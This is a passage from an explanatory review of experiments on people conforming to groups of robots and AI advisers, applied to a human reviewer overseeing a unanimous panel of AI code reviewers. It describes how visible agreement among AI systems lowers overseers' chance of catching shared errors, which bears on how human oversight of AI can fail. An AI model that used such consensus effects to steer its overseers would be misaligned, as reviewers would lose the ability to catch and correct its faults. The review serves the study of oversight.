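Vollmer and colleagues were testing "computers as social actors", the theory that people automatically treat machines by the rules they apply to each other. If the theory is right, disagreeing with three robots should feel at least a little like disagreeing with three people. The adults' results suggest that people can set such pressure aside when the answer is plain. For the programmer with four passes, this is mildly reassuring about normative conformity, but it is weak evidence about informational conformity, because the adults could see the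 answer for themselves.

Vollmer and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with 43 children aged seven to nine, of whom 21 worked alone and 22 sat with the robots. The robots made the children less accurate on the critical trials but not on those where the robots were right, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. On critical trials, 74% of the children's errors matched the robots' answer. The reported statistics imply that this was about 48 of 65 errors, so the children repeated the robots' wrong answer on roughly 18% of critical trials. The experiment didn't test children with human confederates, so it can't show whether they yield more to robots or to people.

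Bower, in *Science News*, quotes Vollmer's suggestion that children may see a robot as a social character rather than a machine. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots into their school. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility and note that robots usually belong to someone, so they can pass on pressure from their owners. That could also happen at work, if an employee hesitates to contradict systems that a manager has chosen.

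### A card game with no obvious answer

Salomons and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had failed because people could see that the robots were wrong. They drew on the psychologists Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer, who argue that Asch's subjects were balancing truth, trust and social solidarity. The subjects wanted to report what they saw, but also had reason to trust their fellow students and take their views into account. This would explain why many of them conformed on some trials but not others.

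On this account, someone doing an easy line-comparison task alongside robots is confident of the right answer and has little reason to trust the group. Salomons and colleagues therefore used a task with no obvious right answer. They did not address solidarity because they thought it mattered more when a group has to reach a joint decision.

Their 30 participants played a version of the card game Dixit with three MyKeepon robots, which are foam-covered, snowman-shaped and 15 cm tall. Each of the 20 rounds went as follows:

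1. A fourth robot, shown on a screen, gave a word such as "irony".
2. The participant chose which of six whimsical drawings best matched the word.
3. Half of the participants then saw how many players had picked each card, without names. The other half saw only the cards.
4. The participant kept or changed the answer.
5. The game master announced the correct card, and the screen showed everyone's final choice.

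In six critical rounds, all three robots chose a reasonable card that differed from the participant's. The robots said nothing in these rounds, so they could influence participants only through their choices. The robots' first choice was correct in three of the rounds and the participant's in the other three.

Participants who saw the robots' choices switched to them in 28.9% of critical rounds (26 switches), compared with 5.6% (five switches) in the control group. Each group had 15 people. Two thirds of those who saw the choices switched at least once, compared with a fifth of the controls.

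Most of this seems to have been informational conformity. When asked why they had changed their answers, 69% of those who had seen the robots' choices said either that the robots were smarter or that a majority was likely to be right. None mentioned peer pressure. One wrote, "I assumed I wouldn't be the lone right one". In the critical round with the word "control", every participant picked the same card at first, and nobody switched. But participants who switched more often also gave higher ratings when asked directly about feeling pressure, so some normative influence is possible.

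The published 29% average combines helpful and harmful switches, because the robots were right in three of the six critical rounds. Always following the robots would have produced three correct answers, the same as never following them. The average therefore doesn't measure overreliance, and a self-reliance rate can't be calculated from it.

#### What happened after the robots were wrong

Participants found out after every round whether the robots had been right, and many adjusted. They switched again in the next critical round 55% of the time after a switch that turned out to be right, and 29% of the time after one that turned out to be wrong. The 29% rate is close to the rate of about 25% among participants who had not switched in the previous critical round. Of those who followed the robots to a wrong answer, 56% never followed them again. These percentages are rough because they come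 from only about 26 switches.

A single visible error can reasonably matter a lot in a short game. Suppose the programmer thinks a new panel is equally likely to be good, with 10% of its verdicts wrong, or poor, with half of them wrong. An error is five times as likely from a poor panel, so after the programmer sees one, the chance that the panel is good falls from 50% to 17%.

If the programmer has seen the panel get 20 verdicts right, the odds that the panel is good are over 100,000 to 1, and they stay above 25,000 to 1 after one error. A panel with a long record of success could therefore keep a reviewer's trust after a mistake that would have ended that trust in the card game. The trust would be justified on average, but it would not help in the unusual case where every system misreads the same document. A reviewer may also learn of a missed fault only months later, if at all.

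### Separating information from pressure

Three years later, the same group tried to measure the two kinds of conformity directly. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2021) had 63 people play a subjective game with three robots and varied what the participants knew before giving a final answer.

Participants who received more information about the robots' answers switched to those answers more often. The researchers took this as evidence of informational conformity. Participants who knew they were in the minority conformed more than those who did not know, and they reported feeling more pressure from the robots. The more pressure participants reported, the more often they conformed, which the researchers took as evidence of normative conformity.

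The separation is not complete, because three others disagreeing with you is also evidence that you may be wrong. People may report this doubt as pressure on a questionnaire. The result still weakens the assumption that machines exert no social pressure on adults. A reviewer could feel uncomfortable being the only one to object, even if the other reviewers are all software and no manager is watching.

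### Larger groups and robots that object

In Asch's experiments, conformity rose little once the majority reached three, but conformity to robots may follow a different pattern. In Shiomi and Hagita's later experiment, *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, 54 people judged lines that differed by 1 to 3 mm, alongside two, four or six Sota robots. The robots again gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 trials.

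Participants followed six robots more often than two or four, with no clear difference between two and four. Women conformed more than men. Nobody judged the lines alone, so some of the answers that matched the robots' must have been ordinary mistakes on a hard task. But such mistakes should have been about equally common in all three groups, so they don't easily explain why six robots had more effect.

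Participants who faced six robots did not report being more influenced than those who faced two, even though they followed the robots more. With 18 people per group, the questionnaire could have missed a small difference. But if people do underestimate how much a larger group sways them, a company can't rely on asking its reviewers whether a larger panel of AI agents sways them more.

*Active Peer Pressure in Human-Robot Interaction* (Katsila, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Nevada, Reno, tested bigger robots and found no detectable difference between groups of four and six. The robots had wheels, cameras for heads, human names and plastic glasses. Twenty people answered 15 line questions with four robots, another ten answered them with six, and six more answered them alone for comparison. Asking the participant to answer in the middle of the group instead of last also made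 no detectable difference.

The thesis included some unusual questions in which two of the three lines were identical and either answer was correct. People readily followed the robots on these. On one of them, nobody working alone chose the robots' option, but 70% of the 20 people facing four robots did. Because the robots' answer was also correct, this shows that robots can influence a choice between equally good answers, but not that they can make people give up an answer they think is right. On an easy question that the robots deliberately got wrong, all 30 participants gave the right answer.

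The robots could also help. On one difficult question, 83% of the people working alone were wrong, compared with 40% of those who heard four robots give the right answer.

Katsila also had some of the robots comment on the participant's choice. They praised agreement and responded to disagreement with laughter or remarks such as "Seriously?" Participants agreed with these robots more often than with silent ones when only one line was correct. One participant reported feeling "stared at and insulted". The evidence is weak because Katsila tested many possible effects and counted each answer as independent, even though each person gave 15. It still suggests that a panel that argues with a reviewer's objection could be harder to resist than one that only displays four passes.

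### A robot among people

A machine may have more influence when it is in a group with people. In *Adults still can't resist*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that Vollmer's experiment put adults in an unlikely situation, because a person is more likely to meet one robot among several people than to be alone with a group of robots. Using Asch's task, they found that adults conformed to a group that included a single robot. The people in the group may have exerted much of the pressure, so this doesn't contradict Vollmer's finding about groups made up only of robots. After earlier studies showed that people sometimes conform to groups made up only of machines, Hertz, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Mixing It Up*, tested groups with different proportions of people and computers.

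The experiment also tested whether a robot could serve as the ally in Asch's experiments. When the robot broke with the majority and gave the correct answer, participants conformed less and became more accurate. A human dissenter had a similar but stronger effect. When the robot gave a different wrong answer, participants repeated the majority's mistake less often but were no more accurate.

So a machine's dissent can make people less likely to conform to a majority, which Asch's experiments with human allies could not show. A fifth system that flagged the double charge might make it easier for the programmer to block the release. If it raised an unrelated false alarm instead, it might break the impression of unanimity without helping the programmer find the real bug. Both predictions are uncertain because the programmer faces a majority of machines, not the human majority that Qin and colleagues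 studied.

### Can ambiguity and trust explain the results?

The usual explanation for these mixed results is that people follow robots when they can't work out the answer themselves and have some reason to think the robots can. The experiments fit this only partly:

| Experiment | Robots | How clear the answer was | Whether adults followed the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckner and colleagues | Four | Some items clear, some not | No detectable effect on either |
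| Shiomi and Hagita, 2016 | Six | Unclear | Uncertain |
| Vollmer and colleagues | Three | Clear | No, though children did |
| Salomons and colleagues, 2018 | Three | Unclear | Yes |
| Salomons and colleagues, 2021 | Three | Unclear | Yes |
| Shiomi and Hagita, later study | Two, four or six | Unclear | More with six than with two or four |
| Katsila | Four or six | Mixed | Yes on toss-ups, but not on one easy question |

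Good evidence suggests that adults seldom follow robots when the answer is plain. The adults in Vollmer's experiment resisted, everyone in Katsila's got the easy question right, and nobody switched on the clear round of the card game. Computer agents without bodies seem to have a similar effect. According to Shiomi and Hagita, a 2015 experiment by Midden and colleagues found that people conformed to a group of such agents only when the task was difficult. A separate line-judgment experiment compared human, robot and computer partners and found that people conformed a little to all three, and more when the lines were harder to judge. How human the partner looked made no clear difference.

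Ambiguity alone does not seem to be enough to make people conform to robots. Beckner's students were given lines that were hard to judge and verbs with two accepted forms, and the robots had no detectable effect on their answers to either. The robots' obvious errors on easy items are unlikely to explain this, because the hard items came first in each task. Half of the students started with the line task, so they judged the hard lines before the robots had made any obvious errors.

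The way the researchers chose the hard lines may partly explain this result. They picked the 15 comparisons on which people working alone had made the most errors, then used those same people's errors as the baseline. Some of those error counts were probably high by chance, so the baseline was likely too high. That would make any extra errors caused by robots harder to detect. The verbs did not have this problem, but a native speaker has little reason to treat a robot as an authority on whether to say "dived" or "dove".

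Trust might explain the rest. In the card game, the correct answer appeared after every round, so people had already seen the robots get some easy rounds right before the first critical one. Beckner's robots had only three warm-up items to build a record. But the studies also differed in other ways. Salomons and colleagues let people revise a first answer, while Beckner's students gave only one, aloud. A proper test would vary the difficulty of the task and the robots' record separately and keep everything else the same.

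Trust may also depend on what people think machines are good at. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants conformed more to an AI than to a person when counting, but more to a person when interpreting images. People followed the robots when matching drawings to words, even though that task is much closer to interpreting images than to counting. They might defer more on a task where they expect machines to excel, such as checking code.

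Children are an exception, because they followed robots even when the lines were easy to judge. Vollmer's explanation is that children see robots as social characters, which is plausible but untested.

### How far the results apply to oversight

The conditions that made adults resist robots are uncommon in real reviews. The right answer about a complicated code change is rarely as obvious as the length of a line, and a company would be unlikely to install an AI panel without evidence that it usually works. Both differences suggest that a reviewer would be more likely to follow an AI panel than the adults in Vollmer's experiment were to follow the robots.

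The robots were also unimpressive. The MyKeepon began as a children's toy, and several of Shiomi and Hagita's participants called the synchronised robots cute. People may defer more readily to systems that do skilled work. Researchers have proposed repeating Asch's experiment with industrial robot arms to see how group size and perceived credibility affect conformity. This would at least test machines that people already work beside.

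Other differences could make a reviewer more independent. The participants received little or no payment (five dollars for the card game, for example) and had nothing to lose by being wrong. Nobody had told them to look for the robots' mistakes. But higher stakes can also increase conformity on hard tasks, as they did in Baron's experiment with human groups.

Most of the groups that researchers compared had only about 15 to 25 people, which is enough to detect a large effect like the one in the card game but too few to rule out a smaller one. A small effect could still matter at a company that makes thousands of decisions a year. If four agreeing systems led reviewers to drop even 5% of their correct objections, the company would miss faults that its reviewers had already found.

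## Experiments with panels of AI advisers

Several AI systems each giving a verdict on a screen resemble the programmer's four reviewers much more closely than a row of robots does. If the cases have correct answers, researchers can count how often people drop a right answer to follow a wrong panel, which was not possible in the card game with robots. However, participants in these experiments take advice rather than check finished work, and most are online workers with little at stake.

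### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person worked on one of three prediction tasks:

- Income: did an American in census data from around 1994 earn more than $50,000 a year? Participants saw seven facts, such as age, education and occupation.
- Recidivism: would a defendant in Broward County, Florida, reoffend within two years? Participants saw eight facts, mostly about criminal history.
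- Dating: did a speed dater want to meet their partner again? Participants saw 11 facts, including how attractive and how funny the dater had found the partner.

Each participant judged 50 cases. For each case, they gave an answer, read the advice and then gave a final answer, rating their confidence from 0 to 6 both times. The advisers appeared one after another, and participants had to pick out the facts each adviser stressed. Because participants had to answer first and then pick out these facts, they could not easily ignore the case or the advice. The experiment therefore measures conformity more than automation bias.

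The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the case. GPT-4o turned each tree's reasoning into a short explanation. Tsuchiya and Baba used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%). Participants' own first answers were right 64% of the time.

The main study had 260 participants and compared panels of one, three and five advisers. Panel size changed little. Average accuracy in the income task was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three, and median accuracy in the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers gave no clear improvement over one in any task, and in the recidivism task three did not help either. The self-reliance rate (correct first answers kept against wrong advice) also showed no clear trend:

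| Task | One adviser | Three advisers | Five advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 38% | 51% |
| Recidivism | 73% | 68% | 73% |
| Dating | 56% | 58% | 61% |

Each of these groups had only 26 to 32 people, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Two opposite effects may also offset each other in the averages, because a larger panel could be more persuasive when it is unanimous but will be unanimous less often.

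### Unanimous and divided panels

Unanimity made a much larger difference than size. With three advisers, participants in the income task kept a correct first answer 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% of the time when one of them dissented. The other tasks showed the same pattern. Unanimity also helped people correct their own mistakes:

| Task | Kept a correct answer, panel unanimous | Kept a correct answer, one dissenter | Corrected a wrong answer, panel unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer, one dissenter |
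|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Recidivism | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Every case had only two answers, so an adviser who disagreed with a wrong majority always gave the right answer. The dissenter was like the ally in Asch's experiments who answered correctly, and the results can't show what effect a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer would have.

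The five-adviser results are weaker. In the income task, participants kept a correct first answer 20% of the time against all five advisers, 51% against four and 68% against three. Only the difference between 20% and 68% was statistically significant. The corresponding rates were 44%, 62% and 67% in the dating task and 58%, 50% and 84% in the recidivism task, and neither set of differences was significant.

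Tsuchiya and Baba also conclude that a single dissenter among five advisers eased the pressure to conform. People who disagreed with the majority switched to it less often when one adviser dissented: 38% of the time instead of 67% in the recidivism task, and 42% instead of 65% in the dating task. In the income task the difference was small and not significant (74% and 88%). These figures combine helpful and harmful switches, so they show that a dissenter made people less willing to follow the majority, but not that it protected them from the majority's errors.

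Unanimous errors were also rare. The self-reliance rate for unanimous panels is based only on cases where the participant was right at first and the whole panel was wrong, and many participants had few such cases or none. The standard deviations published for the five-adviser panels are so large that they could have come from at most nine people in the dating comparison and ten in the recidivism comparison. The three-adviser results are more reliable because they have the same direction in all three tasks, but a figure such as 21% could easily be off by ten points.

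Unanimous advice from three or five advisers also raised people's confidence, by 0.3 to 0.5 points in every task. Confidence fell by about 0.2 points when one of three advisers dissented, and hardly changed when one of five did. The ratings combine cases where the panel was right with cases where it was wrong, but participants couldn't tell which was which, so unanimous errors probably raised their confidence too.

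When five advisers split three to two, participants were no more accurate after the advice than before it. Their confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 in the income task and from 3.54 to 3.13 in the recidivism task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. A simpler explanation is that such a close vote contains little information, so it gave people little help and good reason to be less sure. Participants with five advisers also didn't report more confusion overall than those with one or three.

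### Were the unanimous cases different?

Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned the size of the panel but not whether it agreed, which depended on the trees' predictions for each case. Trees tend to agree when the facts point strongly in one direction, so the unanimous cases probably differed from the others before anyone saw the advice. Participants' first confidence ratings also suggest a difference. In the income task with three advisers, the ratings averaged 3.90 on cases where the panel turned out to be unanimous and 3.47 on cases where it split. The gap was smaller in the dating task and absent in the recidivism task.

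This could make unanimity look more powerful than it is. For example, every tree would probably misjudge the income of a manager with a degree who works 60 hours a week and earns less than $50,000, and so would most people. A participant who got this case right may have been guessing, and might have deferred to a single adviser as easily as to a unanimous panel. When the trees give different answers, a participant who is correct is more likely to have a reason for their answer.

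Tsuchiya and Baba could test this with their existing data. They drew a separate panel at random for each participant, so one participant may have seen a unanimous panel on the same case where another saw a split one. Comparing those participants on that case would remove most of the difference in difficulty. The published analysis instead compares each participant's average on unanimous cases with their average on split cases.

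#### An experiment that randomised whether people saw the agreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by randomly varying whether people could see that the AI's assessments agreed. In their preregistered experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed every car three times: from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half of them also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time, both when the other two assessments agreed and when they disagreed.

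Seeing agreement made people more likely to follow the AI, including when it was wrong:

| | Saw only the combined verdict | Saw all three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice, assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, assessments agreed | 29.2% | 20.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice, assessments differed | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Rejected correct advice, assessments differed | 31.2% | 30.6% |

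Both groups judged cars from the same pool, so difficulty can't explain why the catch rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. This is the best evidence that visible agreement itself makes people less likely to catch an AI error. In signal detection terms, these rates imply that sensitivity (d′) fell from 0.23 to 0.17 and the criterion rose from 0.43 to 0.76. Participants in both groups were poor at recognising wrong advice, and seeing the agreement mainly made them more reluctant to overrule the advice.

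The results also show why comparing unanimous cases with divided ones is risky. Even among people who saw only the combined verdict, the catch rate was nine points lower on cars where the hidden assessments agreed. That gap may be due to chance, since there were only eight wrong verdicts of each kind, but a similar gap would have inflated the apparent effect of unanimity in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

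Visible disagreement, by contrast, had almost no effect. This suggests that agreement discourages people from objecting more than disagreement encourages them. Tsuchiya and Baba's figures fit this reading. In the income task, participants kept 49% of their correct answers against a single adviser, 60% against a divided panel of three, and 21% against a unanimous panel of three. In the other two tasks, the single-adviser figure was also much closer to the divided-panel figure than to the unanimous-panel figure, although the single adviser's errors included both easy and hard cases.

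The three assessments came from one model given different information, not from separate advisers. People might respond more strongly to agreement between systems from different companies. In a related experiment, reported in *One Versus Many*, Taudien, Schiffels and colleagues gave 192 people a prediction that combined the outputs of several models. People gave the combined prediction more weight when they could also see the individual predictions behind it.

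### Counting votes sensibly

People who give way to a unanimous panel may simply be weighing the evidence well. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time, make independent errors, and all contradict a participant who is right 64% of the time. The panel has an 88% chance of being right. If one adviser sides with the participant, the chance that the other two are right falls to 57%. A participant who switched readily when the panel was unanimous and hesitated when it was split would be responding correctly.

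However, the trees learned from the same 500 examples, so their errors were unlikely to be independent. The published averages can be used to estimate how often the panels were right. In the income task with three advisers, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel ended up right 57% of the time. They corrected 90% of their wrong answers and kept 21% of their right ones, so the panel must have been right in only about half of these disagreements. The five-adviser figures give a similar estimate. In the recidivism and dating tasks, the panel seems to have been right about 90% of the time.

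These estimates are rough because they combine averages over different participants, but another result supports them. Participants' accuracy on unanimous income cases did not improve after they saw three advisers' advice, but it did in the other two tasks. So participants deferred to the advisers most often in the task where doing so helped least. They had no way of knowing this, and assuming that the advisers' errors were independent would have led them to trust the panel.

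Participants also didn't count votes in the simplest way. If advisers are equally accurate and independent, only the margin matters. A vote of four to one should then be as persuasive as three to zero, and a vote of three to two should be as persuasive as a single adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did not treat these votes as equal. The table gives the share of initial disagreements in which they switched to the majority's answer:

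| Advisers for and against the majority's answer | Margin | Income | Recidivism | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

At the same vote margin, people switched less often when any adviser dissented. Going from three unanimous advisers to five increased switching little in the income and dating tasks, much as Asch found with majorities of more than three people. The comparison is imperfect because the rows cover different cases and partly different people, but it suggests that participants paid more attention to how united the panel was than to the vote margin.

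That may be reasonable. When advisers usually make the same errors, a fourth and fifth agreeing vote add little information, while a dissent may be a sign that the case is unusual. But people may respond this way only because a unanimous panel looks convincing. Evidence from radiologists suggests that professionals don't allow for overlap even between their own information and a single AI's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists treated the two as statistically independent. They also gave the AI too little weight, so they may be harder to sway than online workers. Several agreeing AIs might sway them more, but this experiment used only one.

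### Is any of this social pressure?

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that their participants were both counting votes and conforming socially. They give four reasons, of unequal strength.

People relied on the panel most in the income task, where they were more likely to see AI as knowledgeable. This is reasonable evidence of informational conformity. But someone carefully counting the advisers' votes would also give more weight to advisers who seem knowledgeable, so the finding fits both explanations. It isn't evidence of normative conformity.

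Another argument, which is weak, is that accuracy would have kept rising as panels grew if people had been averaging the advice or following the majority, and it did not. When advisers share errors, the majority view among five may be barely more accurate than among three, so people who counted votes perfectly might also have gained nothing. A person who follows the majority under social pressure also gets the same answers right as one who follows it after counting.

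Tsuchiya and Baba's third reason is that, in some groups, people switched more often if they felt more pressure or thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves. They tested both correlations in each of nine groups, and three of the 18 were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Pressure was significantly correlated with switching only in the recidivism task with five advisers. None of the correlations was significant with a single adviser, which they take as a sign that a panel has a special influence. But groups of under 30 people are too small to show that the correlations with one adviser differ from those with a panel. In the recidivism task, for example, the correlation between switching and perceived intelligence was 0.26 with one adviser and 0.43 with three.

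Participants' comments are stronger evidence that some people felt pressure. One wrote that when the panel formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along", and another that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring". Others said they deliberately used majority voting as a strategy. The comments don't show how common each reaction was, but average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not clearly rise with panel size.

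So there is good evidence for informational conformity, but normative conformity seems to have affected only some people. *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (Zhong, 2024) similarly found that humans and AI had about equal informational influence, but that normative influence was stronger in human teams. When participants also knew how accurate the information was likely to be, they tended to combine that knowledge with majority rule, and their decisions were sometimes worse.

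#### Advisers with faces and names

If social pressure were important, advisers that seem more human should exert more of it. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with the remaining 88 participants, who saw three advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. In a separate check, people rated the personality of such advisers at 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.4 for the plain ones.

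The human-like features made no clear difference to accuracy or reliance in any task. Self-reliance rates with human-like advisers were 43%, 74% and 56% in the income, recidivism and dating tasks, compared with 38%, 68% and 58% with plain advisers. In the income task, participants with human-like advisers felt more strongly that the decision was their own. Those who felt pressure from the advisers in that task switched more often, and one complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy".

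This fits the experiments in which adults resisted humanoid robots on easy tasks. A panel's influence seems to come mainly from how knowledgeable it appears, and a company can't remove that by making the interface plainer. However, with groups of about 30 people, the study could have missed a small effect, and a photograph beside text is a mild form of social presence.

### Higher accuracy, less protection

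Following a unanimous panel often raised accuracy, even though people kept fewer of their correct answers. This is possible because a panel that contradicts someone is usually right. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a panel on 100 cases, and the panel is right on 90 of them. The rates from the dating task with three advisers would give these results:

| The reviewer behaves as participants did with | Own mistakes corrected, out of 90 | Panel errors stopped, out of 10 | Final answers right, out of 100 |
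|---|---|---|---|
| A divided panel | 33 | 6.5 | 40 |
| A unanimous panel | 53 | 3.2 | 56 |

The more deferential reviewer is right more often but stops half as many of the panel's errors. A reviewer who always deferred to the panel would get 90 answers right, more than either, but would stop none of its errors.

Final accuracy is a sensible goal for someone taking advice, but an overseer can improve on the panel only by rejecting wrong verdicts without rejecting too many right ones. A company that scored its reviewers on overall accuracy would reward them for approving everything. So an experiment can show that a panel improved people's decisions and still give a company reason to worry about unanimous errors.

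How bad this is depends on how well reviewers can choose which verdicts to reject. The deferential reviewer in the table rejects 37 correct verdicts, and the less deferential one rejects 57. At these rates, deference is better unless accepting a wrong verdict does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

### Second opinions

Some experiments add one more adviser to an AI's recommendation. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind, in which people in the United States decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI with 75% accuracy gave a recommendation on every review. Participants did not record a first answer, so the experiments measure how often people followed wrong advice, not how often they abandoned a correct view.

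In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some people also saw another crowd worker's judgment. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the AI about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time overall. Always showing a second opinion reduced overreliance at all three levels of agreement, but also made people reject more of the AI's correct recommendations. With the workers who agreed most, people followed wrong advice about 12 percentage points less often and rejected correct advice about six points more often. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these effects roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not clearly change.

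The reason lies mostly in the disagreements. Lu and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the second opinion affected each decision. For the workers who agreed with the AI most, it implies that a typical participant followed the AI this often on a typical review:

| | No second opinion | Second opinion agrees with the AI | Second opinion disagrees with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |
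| AI right | 87% | 83% | 67% |

A disagreement reduced reliance by 20 points or more whether the AI was right or wrong. People seem to have treated it as a general reason for doubt without working out which side was correct, and many may not have tried to. Half of the participants finished the experiment in under three minutes, which is too short to read all 20 reviews (about 5,800 words) properly. The results are therefore a poor guide to how careful reviewers behave, though they may be a fair guide to hurried ones.

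A fall in overreliance is not enough to show that a second opinion helped, because the opinion itself may be unreliable. Second opinions from the workers who agreed with the AI least reduced overreliance more than those from any other group. But these workers were right only about 42% of the time, judging from how often they agreed with the AI's right and wrong recommendations, which is worse than random guessing.

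The table appears to conflict with the experiments on unanimity. When the second opinion agreed with the AI, people followed the AI no more than people who saw no second opinion, and somewhat less when the AI was wrong. One likely explanation is that everyone with a second opinion also saw it contradict the AI on other reviews, which could have lowered their trust in the AI generally. They still followed the AI much more when the second opinion agreed than when it didn't. Two matching answers are also weaker evidence of consensus than three or five.

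Other studies do find that people rely more on AI advice when a second source agrees with it. *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams* reports that, in four experiments on facial recognition and hiring with about 1,100 participants, people accepted AI advice more readily when a human teammate's judgment matched it. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, in discussions with AI agents, majority agreement changed opinions fastest and most on informative tasks.

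#### When the second opinion comes from an AI

Lu and colleagues' second experiment, with 516 participants, varied whether people thought the second opinion came from another worker or another AI. Crowd workers supplied the judgments in both cases, so only the label differed, and it made no clear difference overall. If people respond more to an adviser's recommendation than to whether the adviser is a human or an AI, replacing one AI in a panel with a human colleague would not in itself make the panel easier to resist.

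In one of the four groups with second opinions, participants believed that the second opinion came from another AI, and it usually matched the first AI's recommendation. This group most resembles a reviewer with two agreeing AI systems, and it was the only one in which overreliance did not clearly fall. Its participants still rejected more correct advice than people with no second opinion, and they were less accurate overall. So a second AI that seldom disagrees may offer little protection against shared errors and still lead people to reject some correct advice.

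The third experiment had 336 participants. Those with access to a second opinion saw one only if they asked, and just over a third ever did. In the group whose second opinions came from the workers who usually agreed with the AI, people who asked at least once followed the AI's wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar people who had no such option. They did not clearly reject more of its correct advice. The result is promising, but it comes from only 31 people, who chose to ask and may have been more careful than the people they were matched with in ways the researchers did not measure. These 31 people also asked only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (47%), so most of them could not reliably tell when they needed help.

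## Discussions and mixed groups of people and AI agents

In the panels described so far, each AI system only gave a verdict, but many products also let agents talk with the person reviewing their work. The programmer could raise the possible double charge in a chat and get four replies defending the code, perhaps while colleagues read along. Experiments on such conversations have mostly dealt with opinions, predictions or shared wording, so they are better evidence of how pressure builds in a conversation than of how many faults a reviewer would miss.

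### One set of arguments, several agents

Someone who argues with five agents may give way because they heard more arguments, not because the agents agreed. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, ruled this out by keeping the arguments the same. They had 94 people talk with one, three or five agents about whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. A single agent presented all the prepared arguments in order, while three or five agents took turns presenting the same ones. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

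Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the discussions. When the agents opposed them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for about 24 minutes of conversation in total. The difference seems to have come mostly from the discussions of video games, since the number of agents made no detectable difference on self-driving cars.

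Agents that took the participant's side could make opinions more extreme. Opinions ended up 0.25 points further from the middle of the scale with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Only the difference between three and five agents was statistically significant, and three agents had less effect than one, so this is weak evidence that larger groups entrench opinions more. If they do, a reviewer who wrongly thinks a code change is sound could become more confident with each agent that agrees.

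People also felt more pressure from several agents than from one. On a seven-point scale of how much they felt they had to agree, they averaged 3.1 and 2.9 on the two topics with one agent, and 3.8 and 3.7 with five, which are again differences of about 0.7 standard deviations. When Song and colleagues asked an open-ended question about pressure, 3% of people with one agent said they had felt some, compared with 12% with three and 20% with five.

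Age may explain part of the difference. The five-agent group had an average age of 32, while the other two groups averaged 38 and 39. Within the five-agent group, younger people reported more pressure on the topic of self-driving cars. If that trend held for everyone, the age gap would account for about 0.2 of the 0.7-point difference on that topic.

The interface probably added to the pressure. A host agent ran the discussion and pointed out when the others agreed with each other. One participant wrote that this "for a split second made me feel like an outsider", and another compared the group to a high school clique, "like mean girls but with AI". Review software that displayed "all four reviewers disagree with you" could have a similar effect.

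#### Did five agents backfire?

Song and colleagues also conclude that five agents pushed some people in the opposite direction. They attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist persuasion that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. On this view, three agents were persuasive, but five were so insistent that some people resisted.

There is little evidence that people rebel against a panel of AI agents because it is large, so a company shouldn't count on its reviewers doing so. People who faced five opposing agents did not move towards them significantly more than people who faced one. But no test showed that they moved away, and their opinions did not become detectably more extreme. Of those who faced five agents, 37% said the agents had influenced them, compared with 29% of those who faced three and 18% of those who faced one. Five agents may have been about as persuasive as three,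 and the study may have had too few participants to detect the effect.

### Does agreement among agents count as evidence?

Song and colleagues argue that their agents produced normative but not informational conformity. Participants' ratings of informational influence did not clearly differ with the number of agents. When the agents opposed them, 32% of participants found the arguments convincing with one agent, 27% with three and 36% with five. The researchers suggest that people think AI agents run on the same system or data, so a second agent with the same view seems to repeat the first. That would be a sensible reaction, since language models share many mistakes.

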